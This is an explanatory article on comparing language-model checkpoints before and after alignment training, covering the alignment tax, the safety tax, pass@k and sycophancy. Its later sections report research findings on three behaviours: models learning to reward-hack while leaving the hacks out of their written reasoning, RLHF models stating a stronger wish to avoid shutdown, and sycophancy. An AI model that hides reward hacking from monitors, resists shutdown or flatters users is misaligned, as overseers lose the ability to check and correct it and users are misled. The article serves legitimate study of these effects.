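# Comparing models before and after alignment training to find unintended side effects

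## What is compared, and what counts as a side effect

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. They then train the base model to be helpful, honest and harmless. This second stage is called alignment training, and it produces the aligned model.

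Alignment training has effects that its developers did not intend. For example, aligned models are often more confident than their accuracy warrants, and their answers to the same question tend to vary less. Researchers look for such side effects by comparing checkpoints from before and after the training. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This comparison, called model diffing, can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. By contrast, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) notes that an ordinary evaluation can detect only what its designers built it to measure.

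A difference between two checkpoints is a side effect if alignment training caused it and the designers did not intend it. Both conditions are harder to establish than the difference itself.

### The stages of training

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example of the usual order of training because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and checkpoints from every stage. Pretraining came first and used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. It trains a model only to give a high probability to the token that actually comes next. A model can capture the statistics of text without serving a user's goals, which Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call an objective mismatch. Two shorter phases completed the base model, midtraining on 100 billion tokens of selected material and another phase on long documents.

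Alignment training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons at length before answering, trained on about 2.3 million examples. SFT rewards the model for resembling the examples but doesn't specify what makes them good.

Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Developers can also choose the preferred answers without human judges. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answers from a large model,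 Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a far smaller model of the same family. They wanted the answers to differ in reasoning quality, but training on these pairs also rewards anything else that separates the two models.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. In Olmo 3, a program checks mathematical answers against a reference, runs code against test cases, and verifies that responses meet the constraints in the prompt. Another language model grades open-ended chat from 0 to 1.

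These objectives affect the model's probabilities differently. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that SFT penalises a model for neglecting any kind of answer found in its examples, which encourages it to spread probability widely. Reinforcement learning only requires the model to place probability somewhere among high-reward answers. Comparing the base model with the finished one shows the combined effect of all these objectives, so researchers need the intermediate checkpoints to separate their effects.

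### Four levels of comparison

The simplest approach is to compare the models' answers, which any paying customer can collect. Kempf and colleagues sent 1,000 prompts from real users to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and had another language model describe and group the differences. They found that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, an undocumented change in style. However, the results depend on the choice of prompts, and the method misses any change that doesn't appear in the answers. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model that others had trained to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. They did not find the assumption because it never appeared in the model's answers to their prompts.

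A finer comparison uses logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) defines the logit difference as the later model's score for a token minus the earlier model's score for the same token after the same text. A positive difference means training raised the token's score. This can reveal changes too small to show up in answers. For example, a model trained on documents about baking cakes may give "cake" a higher score in the middle of an unrelated text but still never write it. The researcher needs scores for the whole vocabulary, but some commercial interfaces return only a few top tokens. In its simple form, the method also requires both models to divide text into tokens in the same way.

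Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token. To read them, a researcher must run both models with full access to their internals. Some directions among these vectors correspond to recognisable concepts, so a researcher can interpret a change even where the models' answers look alike. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the internals could plausibly have exposed the hidden assumption about the user.

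Finally, a researcher who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other without running either model on any text. The result includes every change to the weights and doesn't depend on a choice of prompts. But it consists of billions of small numbers, and the researcher still has to work out how they affect behaviour.

All four levels require a model from before alignment training, which outsiders often lack. Developers of closed frontier models seldom release base checkpoints, and some open-weight models lack them too. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no released base model. In such cases, outsiders can only compare one aligned release with the next, as in the Gemini example, and that cannot show how alignment training changed the original model.

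### What preference training does to probabilities

Some side effects follow from the arithmetic of the objective. RLHF and DPO, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, pursue the same goal: a high average reward, minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. The penalty is a constant β (beta) times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each prompt, the ideal result is

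new probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. With a little rearrangement, the objective becomes β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the model and this ideal distribution. A divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the ideal distribution is the best the model can do.

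Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

Suppose that a question has three possible answers, that the reward favours answer A, and that β is 0.5.

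| Answer | Probability before | Reward | exp(reward / β) | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 7.389 | 4.433 | 0.917 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.062 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.021 |

The products add up to Z = 4.833, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. B remains three times as likely as C because both get the same reward. Entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, falls from about 0.90 to 0.33 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). This is roughly equivalent to going from 2.5 equally likely answers to 1.4.

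Suppose that, over many questions of this kind, A is right 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. Before training, the model's probabilities match these rates exactly, so it is well calibrated. After training, it gives A a probability of 0.917, but A is still right 60% of the time. Always choosing the most probable answer is therefore no more accurate than before. Sampling from the model's probabilities does become more accurate, rising from 46% to 57% because A comes up more often, but this gain is far smaller than the rise in confidence. The same mechanism thus makes the model overconfident and its answers less varied. The example assumes that the reward favours A whether or not A is right on a given question, perhaps because raters like its wording. A reward that tracked correctness on each question would justify the extra confidence.

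The size of the effect depends on β. At β = 2 the probability of A rises only to 0.71, and at β = 0.1 it exceeds 0.9999. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a large β also keeps the model close to a reference model that is less well aligned with human preferences, so developers cannot simply choose a large value.

The same reweighting applies to any trait of an answer, such as its length, its use of bold type or its agreement with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with exp(reward / β) under the original model, divided by Z. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.) A trait therefore becomes more common when this exponential factor is higher, on average, for answers that have the trait than for answers that lack it, whether or not anyone wanted the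 trait. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the change also shrinks towards zero if the original model almost always, or almost never, produced it.

Training departs in several ways from the ideal that the formula describes. The reference model is normally the SFT checkpoint, as Rafailov and colleagues state, so the formula covers one stage and not the whole change from the base model. Training may also fail to reach the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent that distribution, a small β pushes it towards ever fewer valid answers, because putting all probability on one valid answer is easy to learn. Some developers have also dropped the penalty altogether. Ettinger and colleagues left it out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, describing this as common practice, and reported that training remained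 stable and did not over-optimise the reward. Without the penalty, the three-answer calculation is at most an analogy for that stage.

### Intended and unintended change

A fall in entropy can be an intended effect of training. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good assistant should know about the misconception, but its developers do not want it to assert the falsehood in half of its answers. They want training to move probability from the false answer to the true one, which reduces the variety of the assistant's answers.

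Whether a change counts as intended therefore depends on the designers' stated goals. In the Olmo 3 family, for example, Ettinger and colleagues trained the Instruct variant to give short, direct answers and adjusted the lengths of its preference data to encourage brevity. They trained the Think variant to write out long reasoning, and its responses during reinforcement learning averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Terse responses would be a success in Instruct but a side effect in Think.

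Side effects are easy to distinguish from intended changes when researchers set the aim themselves. The model trained to assume a female user also gave shorter, less detailed answers, made more factual errors, and occasionally repeated itself or left answers unfinished. Kempf and colleagues could call these side effects of the fine-tuning because they knew the exact target. Commercial developers state their aims more loosely, and many aims are a matter of degree. A developer who asks for a model that refuses harmful requests has not said how many harmless ones it may also refuse. Without a stated aim, a researcher can report a change and argue that it is bad, but has no grounds for calling it unintended.

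### Differences that training did not cause

Chat formatting is the most common source of false differences. Developers train aligned models on conversations that use special markers to show where each turn begins and ends, and base models have usually never seen these markers. Using the markers for both models gives the base model unfamiliar input, while leaving them out does the same to the aligned model. Giving each model its own format avoids this problem, but then the inputs differ.

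Ettinger and colleagues put such markers into Olmo's midtraining data, and the resulting model wrote them into its answers. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. When they used ordinary text for the same conversation layout, the score was 46.02. They attribute the drop mainly to the software that extracts the answers, which could no longer read them. Someone comparing only the scores would have concluded that the model had lost all its arithmetic ability.

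Sampling settings can also imitate the effects of training. Many evaluations sample at a temperature below 1, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and with a "top-p" cut-off, which discards the least likely ones. The Olmo 3 chat evaluations use a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. If the three answers above are treated as single tokens, these settings change their probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.76, 0.24 and 0, so answer C disappears without any training. Both models therefore need identical settings, preferably ones that leave the probabilities unchanged. Comparing logits on a fixed text avoids the problem because the models generate nothing.

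The hardest confound to remove is that the base model may already have had a good deal of practice as an assistant. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and often includes data formatted as instructions and answers. In Olmo 3, instruction data make up about 6% of the midtraining mix and written-out reasoning about 8%. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the developers of Yi-Lightning introduced instruction data in the last of its three main pretraining stages.

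Rosser and Lee, in a post on the Alignment Forum, measured how much difference this makes in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They counted how often each checkpoint gave a usable answer as an assistant. The rate was 0.6% before midtraining and 14.5% after it. Their own brief SFT, on 1% of the Olmo data, raised it to 49%, and the published SFT model reached 98%. When they started the midtrained model's reasoning with "Okay", a common opening in its training data, or counted only its usable answers, the gap between it and their own SFT model closed entirely for some behaviours. A reasonable gap remained for bold type, refusals and telling users that their feelings are valid.

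A comparison that starts from the midtrained checkpoint understates the influence of assistant-style data, because it misses any assistant-like habits the model picked up during midtraining. It also overstates the change in character, because much of the measured gap comes from the base model's answers not staying on topic. Ettinger and colleagues also released checkpoints from before midtraining, which make a cleaner starting point. But a model that gives a usable answer 0.6% of the time leaves almost no answers to compare, so the researcher has to compare logits, activations or weights instead.

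## 2021 onward: lost capability and altered reasoning

The first side effect researchers tried to measure was the alignment tax, a loss of ability at tasks such as translation or programming when a model is trained to be more helpful and less harmful. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described the tax as a general concern and tested for it on Anthropic's models.

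Their intervention was much lighter than RLHF. They placed a prompt of about 4,600 words before the model's input. The prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They also tried context distillation, which trains a model to predict without the prompt what the original model predicts with it. On two sets of Python programming problems, the smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both the prompt and the distillation slightly reduced accuracy, and model size made no significant difference. But changing the format of the questions affected the scores far more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues concluded that large models lost little capability, but warned that heavier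 interventions might still reduce it.

### The InstructGPT regressions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked the model's answers to train the reward model. They preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. However, RLHF lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

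The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models. DROP and SQuAD v2 test reading comprehension, and DROP questions also require steps such as counting or comparing. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text. A "zero-shot" prompt contains no solved examples, and a "few-shot" prompt contains some.

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
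|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| SQuAD v2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

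Ouyang and colleagues also tested the SFT checkpoint, which shows where each loss arose. Most of the zero-shot loss on DROP came from SFT, before any reinforcement learning. With solved examples in the prompt, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3. DROP scores an answer by its word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right. Solved examples show what form the answer should take, so much of the zero-shot loss may be a change in format rather than in reading ability. On SQuAD and translation, by contrast, SFT lowered scores by 2 to 7 points, reinforcement learning lowered them by another 8 to 14, and solved examples did not restore them.

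The last column shows the remedy. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the training objective, so that the model maximised

average of [reward − β log(new probability / SFT probability)] + γ × average log probability of pretraining text

The part in brackets is ordinary RLHF, with the KL penalty written out for each answer. The new term rewards the model for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data, so the model keeps training on its old task while it learns the new one. γ (gamma) sets the weight of the new term. In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, values of 20 or more reversed the losses on DROP and SQuAD, and 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes.

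Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler fix, raising the KL penalty coefficient β to 100 times its default value on the small model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. The reward dropped significantly, yet scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. A possible reason, based on the formula, is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's customers wrote those prompts, which cover a far narrower range than pretraining text. Almost all are in English, and most ask for open-ended writing or ideas. The penalty therefore doesn't directly limit how the model translates French or answers questions about a passage.

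Mixing in pretraining text doubled the training time and barely raised the zero-shot DROP score. It also reversed part of an intended improvement in truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, one prompt instructed the model to reply that it had no comment unless it was certain. With this prompt, GPT-3 gave true answers 43.8% of the time, the plain RLHF model 94.4%, and the model with pretraining text 61.0%. With an ordinary question prompt, the gap between the plain RLHF model and the one with pretraining text was much smaller, at 75.5% and 71.2%.

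Ouyang and colleagues considered the remaining alignment tax low. They wanted it low because a high tax gives people a reason to use models that are more capable but unaligned.

Lin and colleagues later found a similar loss, with RLHF weakening translation, reading comprehension and question answering, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025). Model merging, which combines the weights of different models, worked best of the remedies they tried, but a slight loss remained. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the choice of preference data as a remedy. It starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which their developers had already aligned, so it measures the loss from additional preference training rather than from the whole change from a base model.

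### Safety training of reasoning models

The question has become more important now that some models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from Qwen 32B Instruct, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal, which they created, pairs every harmful question with the same one-sentence reasoning, a resolution not to answer, followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the reasoning is long and differs from question to question. Huang and colleagues then measured accuracy on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems), and the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

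| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Reasoning training raised accuracy by about 23 points and more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. Safety training then lowered both. The model trained on DirectRefusal almost never gave a harmful answer, but it was less accurate than the model before reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy far less and removed about half of the harmful answers. The ten-point drop on AIME 2024 with SafeChain is only three problems out of 30, but the 43-point drop on MATH500 with DirectRefusal is far too large to be chance.

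Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. Training on DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO's score by eight points without making it any safer, but lowered the score of the other model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, by only one point, or two questions. A larger DeepSeek model had written the reasoning in SafeChain, and Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data do less damage when they resemble what the model would write anyway.

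The experiment is a severe test because the training data contained only harmful questions. Nothing in the data trained the model to keep reasoning at length about mathematics, and DirectRefusal trained it to stop after one sentence. Part of the loss may come from a learned habit of thinking briefly. Commercial developers also train differently. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for safety training and worked on reasoning at the same time. Their own experiment used only SFT, and they left open whether the result extends to reinforcement learning.

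Later work supports their suspicion about unfamiliar data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found the safety tax again in a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1. Average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5% after training on DirectRefusal, and to 40.7% and 21.1% after training on two other safety datasets. They then had the model restate each safety example in its own words and trained it on those versions. With the reworded DirectRefusal, accuracy was 48.7%, while the average safety score fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. Rewording raised accuracy by 21 points for one of the other datasets but only 3 for the other, so unfamiliar wording cannot be the whole explanation. Tiansheng Huang worked on both this paper and the earlier one, so it is not an independent replication. *ThinkSafe* (2026)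 similarly has the model generate its own safety data while researchers steer it towards refusal, and reports a favourable balance of safety and reasoning in Qwen3 and distilled DeepSeek models.

Reinforcement learning seems to avoid the loss more often. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared the two methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised safety training weakened their reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report that they eliminated the tax in models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. They define it as

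safety tax = max(0, reasoning score before − reasoning score after)

Their method trains on safety and reasoning problems together and checks at each step whether the two objectives conflict. Each objective has a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change to each weight would affect it. If the gradients point in partly opposite directions, the method removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes the reasoning gradient. For example, a model with two weights might have a reasoning gradient of (1, 0) and a safety gradient of (−1, 2). The −1 would undo progress on reasoning, so the method changes the safety gradient to (0, 2). For a small enough step, the safety update then does not harm reasoning.

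This protection covers only the reasoning problems in the training mix. Sun and colleagues also favour the problems that conflict least with safety, so that the correction removes less of the safety gradient, and the guarantee does not cover the problems they leave out. Their definition of the tax can also fail to count a loss caused by the safety data. If the reasoning problems raise a model's score by five points and the safety data lower it by three, the tax is zero because the score has risen overall. A run with the same reasoning problems and no safety data would reveal the loss. Sun and colleagues make that comparison for a single training step in their mathematical argument.

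The tax thus persists when developers fine-tune a reasoning model on refusals alone, especially refusals written by another model. It does not appear to be an unavoidable result of safety training. Like the 2022 remedy, the most successful ones keep training abilities the model already had.

### One attempt or many

Benchmarks usually give a model one attempt at each problem, which can hide another kind of loss. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

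Suppose model A solves each problem with probability 0.1, while model B solves 60% of the problems with probability 0.9 each and never solves the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 64 | 0.999 | 0.60 |

Model B does over five times as well as Model A when each gets one attempt, but A overtakes it when each gets nine. B is more reliable but can solve a narrower range of problems than A.

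Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern when they compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training rewards correct solutions and is meant to improve capability rather than alignment. It matters here because developers often use it alongside alignment training, as in Olmo 3.

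Across several model families, training algorithms and kinds of problem, the trained models won when k was small and the base models won when k was large. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. They concluded that the training had made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and that the base model sets the limit. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning. (Researchers have since compared the internal features of a Llama model with those of its reasoning-distilled version.)

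The base models' lead at large k conflicts with the formula for ideal preference training. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula implies a higher chance of success on every problem that the base model can sometimes but not always solve, so the trained model should do at least as well at every k. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that the model produces during training. A correct solution to a hard problem may be so rare that it never comes up, and updates from easier problems, which alter the same weights, can make it rarer still.

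Researchers disagree about whether the base model sets a limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, a planned order of problems, can extend reasoning beyond the base model. Pass@k may also overstate a base model's reasoning ability at large k, since some of its correct answers could be lucky and rest on faulty reasoning. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right one within 256 attempts.

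Whether a solution was already in the base model is also a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any text some probability. If training raises the chance of a solution from one in a million to one in two, the solution was technically available before, but nobody using the base model would have found it. The experiments date from early 2025 and do not show what longer or better-designed training can achieve. They show that training can improve a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, so a comparison of checkpoints should report both measures.

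### Pressure on the written reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its own conduct in its reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, it might write code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to hack without mentioning it there.

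Section 3.4.5.2 of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case of this. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. According to the quoted passage, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by a relative 26% over the run, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

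Based on these figures, if the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, the number that the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would fall from 89 to 80. Someone who compared the two checkpoints by reading their reasoning would conclude that hacking had become slightly less common. To avoid that error, researchers have to look for hacks in the solutions themselves.

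In Google's second run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. This suggests that the decline in the first run was caused by the pressure on the reasoning, and not by hacks becoming so routine that the model stopped mentioning them. The evidence comes from only one pair of runs, and the size of the effect could be quite different in a production model.

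Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model as of October 2026. Nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist. The finding concerns a finished model, so it does not show which stage of training produced the ability.

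## 2022 onward: sycophancy and changed opinions

Alignment training can change a model's answers while leaving its abilities intact. Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's models for sycophancy and for changes in stated opinions. They had language models write the test questions, which let them assemble 154 sets. They then compared models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF, including none. The questions were multiple choice, and a model's "opinion" was the option to which it assigned the higher probability. This method also works for base models because they don't have to write a usable answer.

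Each sycophancy question began with a short biography. In one, Alice, a language researcher, disagrees with the claim that most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track. She then asks whether the assistant agrees with that claim. A sycophantic model chooses the option that matches the biography. Perez and colleagues counted the share of questions on which the model gave the matching option the higher probability, so a model that ignored the biography would score about 50%.

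Sycophancy rose steeply with model size but hardly changed with RLHF. Large models showed it even without RLHF, so by this comparison it was not a side effect of that training. Perez and colleagues thought it might come from pretraining, since the internet contains many conversations between people who share the same views. The comparison did find side effects in other answers. Models with more RLHF expressed stronger political views on gun rights and immigration, and a greater desire to avoid being shut down.

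### Which model counts as "before"

The result surprised the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2023). The prompt gives a base model no evidence that this particular assistant agrees with everyone, so a strong preference for agreement seemed badly calibrated. Nostalgebraist repeated the test in *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*. On the questions about language research, OpenAI's base models davinci and davinci-002 gave the agreeing option average probabilities of 53.7% and 53.5%. Someone with access to GPT-4's base model reported 56.7%. Larger base models were no more sycophantic than smaller ones. But text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, were clearly sycophantic.

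The two studies used different statistics, and a co-author of the 2022 paper suggested that this might explain their conflicting results. If a model gives the agreeing option a 55% probability on every question, the average probability is 55%, but the agreeing option is the most likely answer on 100% of the questions. When nostalgebraist recalculated the results by counting how often the agreeing option was the most likely answer, they barely changed. Ending the prompt with the same words as Anthropic's made little difference either.

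Another suggestion was that Anthropic's model with no RLHF was not a true base model. It might have gone through context distillation, which Anthropic had used earlier and which could have taught it to agree. Ethan Perez replied that the study had not used context distillation. The disagreement remains unexplained. It may come from differences in the pretraining text, which can make a base model more or less likely to continue a conversation with agreement.

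RLHF adds almost nothing to sycophancy when measured against Anthropic's starting model, but nearly all of the sycophancy in OpenAI's models appears to come from fine-tuning when they are compared with OpenAI's base models. However, the re-test could not compare the two sycophantic OpenAI models with their own base model. Both belong to the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI had already withdrawn that series' base model, code-davinci-002, from its API, so the re-test used other base models. It also found that text-davinci-001 was much less sycophantic than text-davinci-002, although OpenAI had used the same type of fine-tuning for both, so the training data evidently matter as well as the method.

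*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compared base models with their aligned versions in four model families. It took questions that both models in a pair answered correctly with a probability above 0.8, then added arguments from other language models for a wrong answer. The base model gave way at least as often as the aligned one in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier turns, Qwen's base model gave way on 92.0% of questions and its aligned version on 37.9%.

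Alignment training therefore seems to have reduced this weakness. But yielding to several other models is different from flattering a user. For a base model, three statements that the answer is A also make A a much more likely continuation of the text. Chat markers may also distort the comparison that uses the model's own turns. The result rules out RLHF as the only source of misplaced agreement, but it doesn't show how often a base model would agree with Alice.

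### What human raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five finished assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a famous poem, even when they could name the right poet. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

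These tests included no base models, so they can't show when the behaviour arose. Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data instead. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset of human preferences and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model that weighted each feature to predict which answer the human had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

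Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers. Optimising answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

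Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, narrowed the explanation further. They pointed out that agreeing with users is often correct, because users are often right. They graded both the user's claim and the answers in three preference datasets, then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The table gives this difference in percentage points.

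| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the source of the pairs that Sharma and colleagues studied, raters leaned towards agreement mostly where it was deserved. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the general claim that raters simply like flattery. They add that even well-deserved agreement could teach a model that agreeing in general earns a reward. A language model graded all these answers, but results from two other graders pointed in the same overall direction.

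### How training amplifies a small preference

A slight tilt in the data can have a large effect on the trained model. The covariance result of Shapira and colleagues gives the size of the effect, and it takes a simpler form for sycophancy. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and suppose that every answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Let p be the original model's probability of agreeing. Let M(agree) be the average of exp(reward / β) over its agreeing answers, and M(correct) the same average over its correcting answers. Then

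new probability of agreeing − p = p × (1 − p) × [M(agree) − M(correct)] / Z

where β and Z are the same as in the formula for ideal preference training. Agreement grows exactly when M(agree) is larger than M(correct). The exponential gives great weight to the highest rewards, especially when β is small. Agreement can therefore grow even if corrections earn a higher reward on average, as long as agreeing answers make up enough of the very best-scored ones.

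Suppose the original model corrects the user 70% of the time. When it agrees instead, its answers are either blunt and low-scoring or warm, well written and high-scoring.

| Answer | Probability before | Reward | Probability after, β = 2 | Probability after, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.70 | 1 | 0.710 | 0.478 |
| Blunt agreement | 0.20 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.018 |
| Warm agreement | 0.10 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.504 |
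| Either kind of agreement | 0.30 | 0.67 on average | 0.290 | 0.522 |

With a strong penalty (β = 2), agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%, as expected from the average rewards. With a weak penalty (β = 0.5), M(agree) is 18.87, M(correct) is 7.39 and Z is 10.83. Agreement then rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × (18.87 − 7.39) / 10.83, or about 0.22, to 52%. The same reward thus reduces sycophancy under light training but increases it under heavy training. A developer who checks only the average reward of each kind of answer would miss the increase.

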